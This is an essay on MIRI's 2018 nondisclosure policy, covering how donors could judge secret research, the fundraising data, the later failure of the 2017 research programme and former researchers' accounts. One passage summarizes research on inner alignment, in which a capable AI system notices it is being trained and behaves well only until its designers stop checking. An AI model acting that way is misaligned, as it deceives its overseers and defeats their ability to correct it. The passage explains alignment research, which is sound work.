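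A silent research group is hard to judge because its silence has many possible explanations. It may have found something dangerous, or have promising ideas that are still too rough to share. Larks also listed worse possibilities. The researchers might have failed to produce anything publishable, enjoy believing that they had exciting secrets, or be doing something bad and not want to get caught. In 2019 Larks added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, though many talented teams have spent years in isolation on something pointless.

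Only the last of the worse explanations requires anyone to be dishonest with donors. A group can fail, or overrate its own secrets, while believing everything it tells them. Larks's word "charlatans" is therefore a little misleading, because a donor who has ruled out fraud still hasn't ruled out most of the worse explanations.

Larks also worried about the effect on other researchers. Larks thought safety research grows when people solve interesting problems, because the results attract new people to the field. If MIRI hid its best work, the field would look less productive than it was. A commenter on LessWrong found it funny that Larks suspected MIRI of having no good research and then, in the next paragraph, complained that it was hiding the field's best. The complaints are compatible, because Larks did not know which was true and either would be concerning.

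### What a donor could infer from silence

An example with made-up numbers shows how much the policy changed the donor's position. Suppose a donor thinks a group's research has a 30% chance of being good. If it is bad, there is a 95% chance the group will publish nothing of note this year.

Suppose first that the group normally publishes good work, so that the chance of silence is only 20% if the research is good. When the group publishes nothing, the probability that its research is good becomes

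(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 8%.

A year of silence is then strong evidence against the group, and the donor should probably stop giving.

Now suppose that the group keeps results private by default, which raises the chance of silence to 90% even if the research is good. The calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.27 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 29%.

The donor has learned almost nothing, since someone who started at 60% would end at about 59%. Two donors who disagreed about MIRI before the policy would still disagree, however closely they followed its announcements, and whether each one gives would depend on what they already believed about MIRI.

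The policy also makes good news rarer. In the example, a group that normally publishes good work has about a 28% chance of publishing something notable in a given year. A donor who sees it should become about 87% confident that the research is good. Under the policy, the donor's chance of seeing anything is below 7%.

Silence can become more informative over time. A good group might hold back its results for one year, but over three years it should find something safe to release. If the chance of silence for all three years is 50% for good research and 95% for bad, the donor's 30% estimate that the research is good falls to about 18%. MIRI's warning about very long delays would justify a smaller reduction.

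The example assumes that adopting the policy is not itself evidence about the group, which a suspicious donor would dispute. A group with no results has an extra reason to stop publishing. If bad groups were twice as likely as good ones to adopt such a policy, the announcement alone would lower the donor's probability that the group is good from 30% to about 18%.

A LessWrong commenter who had endorsed donating to MIRI for several years replied to Larks that MIRI had been cautious about publication even when it had a real result. After Scott Garrabrant came up with logical induction, MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to disclose it. A group merely covering up a lack of results would not have done that. The 2010 case supports the same conclusion, since MIRI was already withholding things long before it had a large budget to justify. So a donor has fairly good grounds for treating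 the policy as sincere, but this only restores the earlier figure of about 29%.

Whether 29% is enough depends on what else the donor could fund. If a donor thought there was a 60% chance that CHAI's research was good, good MIRI research would have to be about twice as valuable as good CHAI research to make up for the difference. Someone who considered MIRI's approach irreplaceable could easily believe that. Larks had praised MIRI for this quality and still declined to donate, which suggests that Larks either thought MIRI's chances were low or objected in principle to funding research on its authors' word. The phrase "in good faith" seems to fit the second explanation better.

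### Trusting the researchers, or someone who has read the work

Larks considered two ways in which a donor might reasonably pay for secret research.

One was for "impeccably deontologically moral" people to do it, meaning people who would keep to rules such as honesty even when breaking them seemed to do more good. Larks also wanted the donor to understand their moral code. This is sensible to look for in people who think they may be saving the world, because they could otherwise persuade themselves that misleading a donor was justified. Larks did not think MIRI met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations.

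Four months later, Habryka cited the integrity of MIRI's core staff, but his standard was lower than that of Larks, who wanted people who would follow moral rules almost without exception. They also had different ideas about how to invest. Larks thought that many funders in the San Francisco Bay Area looked mainly for a very clever person who understood the problem. Larks saw some merit in this approach but gave more weight to past results, and worried that it favoured persuasive speakers and the funders' own friends. An individual donor with no friends at MIRI could not have used this approach.

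The other remedy was for major donors to become insiders who would read the secret research, check that it was worth supporting, and endorse it for smaller donors to rely on. If MIRI did not care about keeping its small donors, the major donors could pay for everything. Larks remarked that if MIRI was already doing this, it was keeping the arrangement secret, which was perhaps reassuring about its ability to keep secrets.

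This was the better remedy, because it would give donors evidence about the research as well as the people. It also fits Larks's view that a new charity should depend on people who know it closely, and turn to the wider public as it builds up results that outsiders can check, much as a start-up later sells shares on the stock market. MIRI was 18 years old when it adopted the policy, which made it about as hard to check as a start-up. Larks's view implies that MIRI should then have gone back to relying on informed insiders. MIRI did come to rely on a few large funders, but nobody told the public whether they were informed.

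How much an endorsement should sway a donor depends on who gives it. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an independent expert would endorse 80% of good research programmes and 20% of bad ones. The expert's endorsement would raise a donor's estimate of the chance that MIRI's programme was good from 30% to 63%. An endorsement from a friend of the researchers, who would endorse 90% of good programmes and 60% of bad ones, would raise it only to 39%. The donor would also need to know that whoever read the research was free to publish a negative verdict. Otherwise MIRI could show its work to several people and announce only the favourable opinions.

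METR (November 2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, did something similar. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, but the public still got a conclusion from an outsider that had seen the evidence.

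Larks also wondered whether MIRI's employees might leak news of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas secret. They might well leak news of fraud. But bad research was a more likely problem than fraud, and an employee who thought the research was going badly would have nothing scandalous to report.

In 2018 Larks planned to try another approach and pay individual researchers after they had produced useful work, without asking them to apply. This removes most of the need for trust, since the donor can read the work before paying. But it does not help a group that needs to pay salaries now and may not publish for years. It also worsens the other side of Larks's dilemma, because researchers would be paid only if they published.

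### Replies to Larks

The most detailed reply came from the LessWrong commenter, who said that MIRI's work had received little more checking when it was open. Most academics and companies had no interest in it. A few people, such as Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with it, and the commenter was sad that they no longer could. But Christiano and Dai had mostly said that they did not see why it would work, and the commenter doubted that they would ever have proved it would fail.

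The commenter had never relied on outside experts anyway. They had found most of MIRI's papers confusing and had rarely changed their mind after reading one. They donated because MIRI's leaders seemed to think clearly and had recognised the danger of AI early. *Embedded Agency* was the first thing that made the purpose of the technical work clear to them. The policy took very little away from a donor like this, who could tolerate three or four years without explanations if a good one came at the end.

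That is a reasonable account of one donor's position, but it underrates what the few outside readers contributed. Christiano and Dai could be useful to donors without proving MIRI wrong, because if two capable people study a research programme and can't see why it would work, that is evidence against it. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had also found gaps in one of MIRI's proofs. Donors are better off when outsiders can check research, even if few do, partly because a worried funder can always hire someone to read it.

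The commenter was not entirely comfortable with the policy either. They thought that secrecy was bad for public discussion, and that people concerned about AI had noticed the good reasons for secrecy but had not planned how to keep that discussion working. At the end of 2019, Soares still had not published the solution to the tiling agents problem that he had announced a year earlier. The commenter trusted that he had solved it, but hoped that MIRI would write up at least a few clear results.

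They also disagreed about MIRI's reports on its own progress. In its appeal to donors that December, MIRI (2019) said that progress had been slower than expected but steady. Larks gave this little weight, because he or she thought that differences in how well organisations said they were doing mostly reflected large differences in how optimistic they were and how keen to sell themselves. The commenter thought an unflattering report was more credible than a cheerful one would have been. MIRI was asking for money, so it had an obvious reason to make its work sound better.

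Both have a point. Larks's objection applies to comparisons between organisations, and donors would be wrong to prefer a boastful charity to a modest one because of their annual reports. But an organisation's general optimism affects its forecasts as well as its results, so results that fall short of the forecast are informative. In December 2019, a donor should have become somewhat less confident in the private research. The report was also valuable as a warning. The commenter said that without such reports, donors might learn only after five years that MIRI had long considered the research doomed.

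A researcher whose work MIRI funded argued instead that donors could fairly judge an organisation by its public output alone, even if it kept some of its work private. The researcher compared the private work to a charity's management costs. Donors would prefer less of both, all else being equal, but a charity with high overheads may still do more good per dollar than one with lower ones.

This suggestion is practical because a donor can count the private research as worth nothing and see whether the rest justifies the cost. But it set a demanding standard for MIRI, which spent about $6 million in 2019, while CHAI spent about $2 million. MIRI's public work alone would have had to be worth three times as much as CHAI's to be equally good value. Larks did call some of that work excellent, namely the paper on inner alignment by Hubinger and his co-authors, and Hubinger's research at MIRI was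 public by default. But MIRI had hired most of its new staff to work on things it did not intend to publish.

The same researcher published the vast majority of their own work and did not pursue ideas that seemed likely to increase the risk from AI. Soares had described this habit as a major obstacle to finding deep insights, and had adopted the nondisclosure policy partly to overcome it. So at least one MIRI-funded researcher was working well enough without the freedom that secrecy was supposed to provide.

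In another online discussion, a commenter defended giving money to capable people without asking them to keep proving themselves. Under this "generalized MIRI donor strategy", as the commenter called it, donors would find people who had already done good work and seemed to want to solve the problem, then give them enough money to stop worrying about appearances. Another commenter objected that almost no donor could judge work on AI alignment, and that researchers would end up producing whatever impressed donors. The first commenter conceded that people who could not judge the work should perhaps let a more technical friend decide, or give to something else. For most of MIRI's small donors, letting a friend decide would be a smaller-scale version of relying on a trusted insider.

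Supporters also pointed out that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a MIRI paper, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by Soares and Ben Levinstein. MIRI had suggested that Larks mention the acceptance, and Toner later cited it in her grant write-up. According to MIRI, Soares and Levinstein had presented the paper at a workshop in 2017, so it was evidence about work that MIRI had done before the policy. Larks was more interested in two philosophers who had criticised MIRI's decision theory that year. Larks thought that most of their criticisms were mistaken, but that the philosophers had shown that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking. Larks suspected that secrecy had worsened the researchers' isolation from academia.

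### The verdicts of 2020 and 2021

In December 2020 Larks declined again, in a friendlier tone. Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and a good track record, and that the little it released was strong, but could not support giving money to a large organisation that had gone for many years "without tangible evidence". By then MIRI had about $13.4 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly two years. A few days later MIRI announced that its 2017 research programme had largely failed, which Larks had not known. Larks added a note to the review without assessing the news.

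This verdict is a response to the argument that Larks had unfairly expected results so soon. One year without visible results under the policy was weak evidence, but the policy was now two years old and the private programme almost four. Larks argued that donors should eventually see some results for their money, but did not claim to know that the research was bad.

Larks may also have paid for a little of MIRI's work without meaning to. In December 2019 Larks decided to donate to the Long-Term Future Fund, because it gave small donors access to projects they could not find themselves. The fund made its third grant to MIRI the following April. Larks had already complained that the fund's support for large organisations was in effect a mild tax on donors like Larks. In 2020 Larks gave to the fund again, but wished it would not support any group big enough to run its own fundraising campaign.

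The 2021 review applied the same standard to the Future of Humanity Institute. Oxford University had apparently stopped the institute from raising money for a time, so the institute could not share its finances. Larks did not know why, and wrote that the lack of disclosure made it very difficult to investigate the institute properly.

But Larks's own advice had also become harder to check. Larks had acquired many conflicts of interest since the previous review, was ethically obliged not to reveal some of them, and told readers to assume that there might be a conflict involving any organisation in the review. This was honest, but readers still had to rely on advice they could not fully check, which Larks had refused to do as a donor to MIRI. Their position was milder than Larks's had been, because they could still read the papers and disagree.

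### What happened to MIRI's fundraising

If many donors had reacted as Larks did, MIRI's public fundraisers should have raised less money. MIRI (2018) gives the final total for the fundraiser at the end of 2018, and MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives the total for the one in December 2019.

| | 2018 fundraiser | 2019 fundraiser |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | $946,981 | $601,120, including matching |
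| Donors | 345 | More than 250 |
| Average per donor | About $2,700 | About $2,400 or less |
| Targets | $500,000 (met) and $1.2 million (missed) | $1 million (missed) |
| MIRI's planned spending for the next year | $4.8 million | $6.8 million |
| Amount raised as a share of that spending | 20% | 9% |

The total fell by more than a third in a year, and by more than half as a share of planned spending. Soares had predicted that the policy would make it harder to raise money, and these figures are consistent with his prediction, but they are poor evidence that the policy caused the fall.

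MIRI opened the 2018 fundraiser four days after it announced the policy, so both totals come from after the change. Comparing them with 2016 and 2017 does not help much, because MIRI's totals for those years include grants and gifts from outside the year-end campaigns. Some 2017 donors had also become suddenly rich from cryptocurrency, and its price fell steeply in 2018. A few large donors can also change a total greatly, and Vitalik Buterin's 2017 gift was bigger than the entire 2019 fundraiser.

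Open Philanthropy greatly increased its support for MIRI in 2019, which might have led some small donors to give elsewhere even if MIRI had been publishing everything. MIRI's report of slow progress may have put off others. To isolate the effect of secrecy, one would need to know how much the same people gave to other AI charities in those years, or at least to ask the donors who left. Even Larks, who explained the decision more fully than most donors do, gave two reasons for it.

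Individual donors also had trouble finding out how much their money mattered. In its December 2019 appeal, MIRI said $1 million would put it in a great position for the coming year. A reader asked whether MIRI was expecting any large grants that the appeal did not mention. MIRI replied that it had counted every grant it knew about or thought very likely, but left out any whose arrival or size was uncertain. Two months after the fundraiser, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million, nearly 13 times what the fundraiser brought in.

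Larks disliked Open Philanthropy's limit on its share of a charity's budget, usually 50% or 60%. Larks thought that at best the limit made the charity spend money on finding other donors, who then had to investigate it for themselves, and at worst it left good projects unfunded. Having to persuade other donors is also a weaker check on a charity when those donors cannot read its research, because they have little to investigate.

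## What became of the private research

Without access to the research, donors had little evidence of its progress except MIRI's own reports, which became gloomier each year. MIRI was hopeful in November 2018, and disappointed but still optimistic in December 2019. In December 2020 its leaders stopped treating the 2017 research programme as their main effort.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

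When Nate Soares announced the nondisclosure policy, he expected it to bring a "significant net speed-up". He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough basic confusion about alignment before anyone built AGI, if it hired the right people quickly. Its researchers would write software to test their intuitions, and would get clear answers to some questions, such as whether a program passed its type checks or whether they had a proof.

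Feedback like this catches mistakes in small steps, but a program can pass every check and still be useless as a replacement for gradient descent. MIRI needed some other measure to judge the research programme as a whole.

A year later Soares was judging progress largely by how confused he felt. In MIRI's December 2019 appeal, he wrote that progress had been slower than expected but steady, because each week he was less confused than the week before. He and his colleagues would get stuck, stare at a difficulty for hours, and then realise that they had been thinking about something wrongly. Sometimes they found that a single tool, such as order theory (the mathematics of relations like "less than" and "part of"), suited three problems that had seemed unrelated. Separate pieces of their theory would then turn out to be the same, which made the theory simpler.

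Mathematicians value this kind of simplification because it often means they have found the right concepts. But someone working out the details of a mistaken theory can also feel less confused every week. Soares did not think feeling less confused was enough. He had expected more exciting results by then, and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. He still expected to see such results "reasonably soon", though he added that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

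That caveat was reasonable, but it kept donors from being able to treat another year without public results as a failed forecast. Soares, who could see the work, changed his mind within a year.

In MIRI's December 2020 report, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's newsletter that month was milder, reporting that the project had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI had decided to scale the work back.

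The failure was two people's judgement about where to spend their time. Soares did not report an experiment that refuted the approach or a proof that it could not work. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory, and thought someone might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how MIRI had carried them out. Staff later explained that the leaders' main complaint was that MIRI's research was producing some results, but too slowly to make a difference in time.

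MIRI's spending rose quickly while the programme was running. It expected to spend $3.5 million in 2018. In 2019 it spent about $6 million, more than the $4.4–5.5 million it had forecast. In December 2020 it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and it later put the figure at $7.7 million, its highest annual spending. These figures cover all of MIRI's work, including agent foundations, recruitment workshops and the move out of Berkeley during the pandemic, so the three-year total of about $17 million is an upper limit on what the programme cost in that time. MIRI called the programme its largest research focus, so a substantial part of the money probably went to it.

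### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares was unsure why the project had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong.

Anyone thinking of trying again would need to know why the research had failed. If MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, a team with different skills could take it up. If the problem was too hard for twenty people in four years, a larger or more patient group might solve it. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the work. Soares could not tell which explanation was right, and outsiders could not help him because they had not seen the research.

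Soares also thought AGI might arrive before research at this pace could produce anything useful, so it was better to give up and look for projects with a real chance of success. That judgement depends on when one expects AGI. A programme that needs 30 years is a failure if AGI is 15 years away, but it may be a good investment if AGI is 50 years away. Someone who expected AGI later than Soares did could have believed everything in his report and still wanted to fund the research.

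The deadline also weakened one reason for secrecy. In 2018 Soares had argued that if AGI was close, MIRI's theories would have little time to make AI more powerful. By the end of 2020 he thought the programme was moving too slowly to succeed in the time left, which was a reason to worry less about publishing the parts MIRI had abandoned. There were still reasons to keep them private, since some staff were trying to rescue the work and a failed idea might still help make AI more powerful. MIRI did not discuss in its report whether to release any of it.

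MIRI linked the decision to stop to a change in how its researchers lived during the pandemic, when many of them formed groups that lived and worked together in fairly rural places. MIRI reported that research there felt faster, with shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most for its plans. The biggest resulting change of course was the move away from the 2017 programme. This suggests that MIRI could have found out sooner that the programme was not working well enough. Outside critics might also have helped it find out sooner, although Paul Christiano and others had doubted agent foundations for years without persuading MIRI to drop it.

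After the decision, some staff left MIRI because it was moving away from the research they were best suited for. Others stayed to try to rescue the programme, and others moved on to different experiments. A year before the decision, MIRI had planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. Instead, its team was largest in 2020, and by 2022 MIRI had scaled back and was spending $5.4 million a year.

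MIRI did not yet know what would replace the programme. It might house several approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or reuse some of the 2017 ideas in another form. It continued to support the old programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. The agent foundations team lasted until 2024, although some readers had thought MIRI was giving up on that work too.

### What MIRI has disclosed since

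Outsiders know little about the private research beyond Soares's 2018 description and the fact that the researchers found order theory useful, and MIRI's later accounts add very little. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris described his own part as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. He also interviewed engineers, taught at recruitment workshops and managed a programme that paid people to study machine learning. Nobody could reconstruct the method or work out where it went wrong from these descriptions.

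The frankest later comment came from an employee in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 appeal. A reader had asked which projects had failed despite being justifiable at the time. Speaking personally, the employee named an ambitious research project involving many people, and said that it was "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the project to 2020 and 2021, so an outsider cannot be sure whether it was the end of the 2017 programme, an attempt to rescue it, or something else.

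The same employee thought the percentage chances of success that MIRI's staff privately gave their projects tended to be about right. That would be valuable to a donor, because a group that gives its projects a 10% chance and succeeds with one in ten is judging them well, even though it usually fails. But MIRI had not published a percentage for the 2017 programme. Its public forecasts were that the staff did not expect the research to die soon and that exciting results would come reasonably soon, and the second forecast was wrong.

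A smaller test of MIRI's promises is the paper Soares promised in 2018 on the solution to the original tiling agents problem. MIRI did not include it among the write-ups it highlighted in its reports for 2019 and 2020. In 2024 Abram Demski, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI, still described tiling as his main research programme. He wanted to find conditions under which an agent can trust another that is at least as intelligent. His question was broader than the original one, so his work does not show that Soares's solution was wrong. But the missing paper is a greater loss because at least one capable researcher had an obvious use for it.

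This problem came from the published agent foundations agenda, and MIRI had already announced that Soares had solved it. Fear of revealing a capabilities insight is therefore unlikely to explain the delay. A more ordinary explanation is that Soares, as he had written, was no longer putting much time into papers.

Failed research is more useful to other people when it is published. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that Yudkowsky has linked to papers on corrigibility, the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it, and labelled them as failures. Other researchers can read those papers to see what MIRI tried.

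### What former researchers said about working in secret

Three former MIRI researchers have described what secrecy was like there. They worked at MIRI at different times, and none of them gave a full account of the 2017 programme.

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she saw the programme begin but left before the 2018 announcement. In Taylor (2021), *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other about their work, since someone on a secret project might have to reveal that it was secret. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor learned almost nothing about the secret projects. People also discouraged her from writing a blog post about when AI would arrive, because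 they thought open discussion could make it arrive sooner.

If her account is right, MIRI gave up part of what it hoped to gain from secrecy. Soares's best argument for the policy was that researchers could share ideas with each other first and worry about the dangers later, which would be hard if they were not supposed to ask what their colleagues were doing. The rules may have changed by late 2018, but other former staff seem to have had similar complaints. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), one participant had heard from past employees that managers asked them to build a piece of software without explaining its purpose, and Kwa had heard similar accounts. These reports are second-hand, and withholding the purpose is a natural way to protect a secret, but a programmer who doesn't know what a tool is for will make worse choices about how to build it.

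Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, after a period in which her work, friendships and attempts at self-improvement were closely connected. She thought MIRI's secrecy had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that people outside MIRI were mainly responsible, though he admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point. Taylor disputed his account. A public argument cannot establish the cause of one person's illness, and a donor can learn little from this one about the quality of MIRI's research.

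Soares replied that he valued Taylor's work and believed she was honestly reporting what she remembered, but thought she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He gave the example of a possible plan for using advanced AI, which he said he had meant as an illustration but she had taken as something MIRI had to do. Taylor added his clarification to her post. She also wrote that she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret going there.

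*Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) argues that the rules hid the information Taylor needed to judge whether they were necessary. She took one exchange at MIRI to imply that the institute already knew of a working design for AGI, an idea she later called ridiculous. MIRI's later reports give no reason to think it had one. But someone who half believed it did would have accepted very strict secrecy and had no way to check. Although Taylor worked at MIRI, she was hardly better able to check than its donors were.

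Kwa worked on a different project from September 2022 to September 2023. A small team tried to understand how an idealised mind would pursue goals. Soares guided them loosely, meeting them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. They usually dropped a problem after a few days or months because they found it intractable or irrelevant. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results and blamed several things besides secrecy, including the team's inexperience and its difficulty communicating with Soares.

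Secrecy made the work harder. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were close to capabilities insights, and the team needed his approval to pass on anything he did tell them. The purpose of the project was to learn to think as Soares did, so the members could hardly tell which of their ideas came from him. They would have needed a long conversation about where each idea came from before sharing it, so they tended not to share anything.

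MIRI worried that this way of thinking would spread to other alignment researchers and from them to OpenAI, where it would help people build more powerful AI. Kwa thought the team did not have enough evidence for this, and suggested that such a project should start in public and become private once it produced impressive results, because a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. That would have given the team early criticism while its ideas were least dangerous. Early publications might have led competitors to the breakthrough, but this risk was small for a team that was stuck.

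Outside criticism changed Kwa's view of several months' work. Late in the project, the team talked to Shlegeris, a well-informed outsider, who pointed out that its ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to make easy discoveries likely. Kwa would have left sooner if the conversation had happened earlier. A colleague who had joined in May 2023 objected to the overall impression Kwa gave, so not everyone on the team had the same experience.

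Demski, who had spent longer at MIRI, drew a similar lesson. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he felt somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. He thought it lacked the feedback that public research gets and was significantly slower as a result, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He still accepted that some research, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously capable, should be secret.

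Demski also found it hard to see how secret research would do any good. People at MIRI had assumed that if they came up with something good enough, something would happen, but he was never clear on what. Soares had given a partial answer in 2018, when he wrote that MIRI would eventually have to share its findings with the people building AI. If a MIRI researcher did not know how that would work, MIRI had either not planned it in much detail or not told him.

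These accounts do not fairly represent MIRI's staff. Taylor wrote about a very bad period in her life, Kwa about a disappointing project, and Demski just after MIRI had closed his team. People who were happy with the arrangement had less reason to write about it. Demski's opinion still deserves some weight, because he had done both secret and public research at MIRI and was comparing them. Soares's evidence in 2018 also consisted of researchers' impressions of how well they worked.

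### What MIRI published in the same years

MIRI continued to publish some research while the private programme was running, but warned in 2020 that this work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. It had several other lines of research besides the 2017 programme, and most of that work was also private. Its publications are therefore a poor guide to how well the private research went, but they show what some of its researchers and associates could do in public.

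*Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper on inner alignment by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, was the best received. It considers whether training could produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. Suppose designers train a program to find the way out of mazes, and the exit is always green. The program may learn to look for the exit or to look for green things, and it will behave the same way in training in either case. If someone then paints the exit red, the program may still navigate well but head for green things instead. A more capable system might notice that it was in training and behave well only until its designers stopped checking.

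Scott Garrabrant, a co-author, thought the paper was about as important as *Embedded Agency* for explaining the difficulties of alignment. MIRI was very happy with the discussion and research it prompted elsewhere. In 2020 Hubinger used its distinction between inner alignment and outer alignment (whether the goal in training is the right one) to compare eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. The paper's success owed little to MIRI's private research, because the paper was well under way before Hubinger joined the staff and his research there was public by default.

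MIRI considered two other pieces of work its most interesting public research of 2020. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. The usual mathematical picture of an agent begins with a separate agent and environment that exchange signals through a fixed channel. Garrabrant wanted to describe agents without assuming such a boundary, so he started with a set W of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of choices for the agent, a set E of possibilities for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world in W to each pair. One can draw it as a table with choices as rows, possibilities as columns, and the resulting world in each cell.

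More than one table can describe the same situation. If two sailors are steering a boat, the agent can be the crew, with a row for each combination of their choices, or just the first sailor, with the second sailor's choices moved into the columns along with the weather. Garrabrant used comparisons between such tables to define when one agent is part of another. Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, had written an overview of the theory by the end of the year, according to MIRI.

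The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A standard Bayesian reasoner spreads its confidence over a list of hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for what will happen. This works well if the truth is on the list, but it usually isn't, because the real world is far too complicated for a reasoner inside it to describe exactly. Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that leave some probabilities unspecified, and the reasoner chooses the action with the best guaranteed result.

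For example, suppose an urn contains 30 red balls and 70 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays $1 if the next ball is red is worth 30 cents. A bet that pays $1 on black could be worth anything from nothing to 70 cents, so a reasoner of this kind values it at nothing and prefers the bet on red. A bet that pays $1 on either black or yellow is worth exactly 70 cents, because the unknown proportions no longer matter. The reasoner can use what it knows without inventing probabilities for the rest. Kosoy later used a version of the theory in a proposal for an AI that would work out what people want by identifying the goal-directed programs that were running in the world before anyone switched the AI on.

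Kosoy and Appel also published a revised paper on the subject of *Optimal Predictors*, the draft that Open Philanthropy's reviewers had read in 2016.

Open discussion sometimes improved ideas in ways that private research could not. Around December 2018, Demski lost confidence in the usual approach to decision theory, which treats learning and deciding as separate problems. He tried to explain why in public and talked to Daniel Kokotajlo about it. Kokotajlo then wrote *The Commitment Races Problem*, about agents who hurry to make binding commitments before their rivals do, and Demski thought it captured a good part of what he had meant. Kokotajlo could help write up the idea because Demski had shared it.

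The success of MIRI's public research does not show that openness helped, because the private programme had the much harder aim of replacing the main method of machine learning. Garrabrant and Kosoy were working on mathematical theories, where a new way of describing agents counts as progress even if nobody can build anything with it. MIRI also chose what to publish, and had no reason to write up less interesting results from the public research. None of the public theories had solved alignment, and Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about most approaches in the field, including those that did well by ordinary academic standards.

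### How the expectations of 2018 turned out

| Soares's expectation in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Secrecy would make research significantly faster | Progress was slower than expected in 2019, and MIRI scaled the programme back in 2020 |
| Good engineers could speed up the research | MIRI doubled its research team in about two years, without the results it wanted |
| Secrecy would make recruitment harder, but MIRI could offset some of this | MIRI had added eight researchers by December 2019, and a ninth was due to start |
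| MIRI would get less useful feedback from outside | Kwa and Demski thought poor feedback had held their research back |
| Raising money would be harder | The public fundraiser shrank, but Open Philanthropy gave much more |

MIRI did better at hiring than its policy might have suggested. At the end of 2017 it set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, and it nearly succeeded. It found most of them through its workshops for computer scientists, and it ran eight of these in 2019. Edward Kmett moved to Berkeley that year to work more closely with the team. The policy may still have put off people who never applied, or made it harder to choose among those who did. Talented people may well have seen the research and liked it, as an outsider could reasonably have inferred, but the programme failed anyway, so their enthusiasm was weaker evidence of the research's promise than it seemed.

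The hiring also tested Soares's belief that MIRI could now turn engineers' time into research progress. MIRI doubled its number of researchers without getting the results he had hoped for, which counts against that belief. But new staff need time to learn, and some had been there only a few months when he reported slow progress.

It is harder to tell whether secrecy made the research faster or slower. Soares had predicted that MIRI would work faster in private than in public, but nobody knows how fast it would have worked in public. The slow progress shows that he was too optimistic about the programme, though he could still have been right that openness would have made it slower.

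The failure itself says little about secrecy, because most research this ambitious fails. Suppose that such a programme has a 90% chance of failing if secrecy does no harm, and a 95% chance if it does. Someone who began with even odds on whether secrecy was harmful should, after one failure, put the probability at

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Kwa's and Demski's accounts are better evidence than this, because they describe how secrecy affected the work. They make it more likely that the loss of criticism outweighed the freedom to think in private, at least for some researchers. Soares doesn't mention secrecy in any of his three possible causes, but it could have contributed to two of them, because an outsider might have noticed a mistake in the theory or a better way to carry it out.

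Whatever the cause, other researchers could learn almost nothing from the failure. Someone with a similar idea for replacing gradient descent would know only that MIRI had tried something like it for almost four years and lost hope.

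## MIRI's appeals to donors after the programme ended

In December 2020, having lost hope in the 2017 research programme, MIRI put off its next formal appeal to donors until its plans were "more solid". It still accepted donations, and it expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. The delay was fair to small donors, who could not have judged plans that MIRI had not yet made. The next formal appeal came five years later, and by then MIRI was no longer mainly a research institute.

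### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In May 2021, two earlier donors gave MIRI almost $20 million, though it was not running a fundraiser. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) explains that most of the money came from the anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017. The investor gave 3,001 MKR, tokens used to govern a project on the Ethereum network, and MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. This made the investor MIRI's largest supporter ever, ahead of Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin's gift, which surprised MIRI, was 1,050 ether worth $4,378,159.

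The investor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of the gift a year from 2021 to 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. MIRI did not mention any limit on what it could spend the money on, and the investor did not know how MIRI would use it. MIRI began moving from alignment research to communications and policy in 2023, so about two thirds of the gift became available only after the change had begun.

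MIRI did not report the investor's reasons. Both donors gave after MIRI had announced the failure, so the failure evidently did not deter them, but their gifts are weak evidence of what they thought of the research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) says that MIRI has tended to get a lot of support from cryptocurrency donors in boom years.

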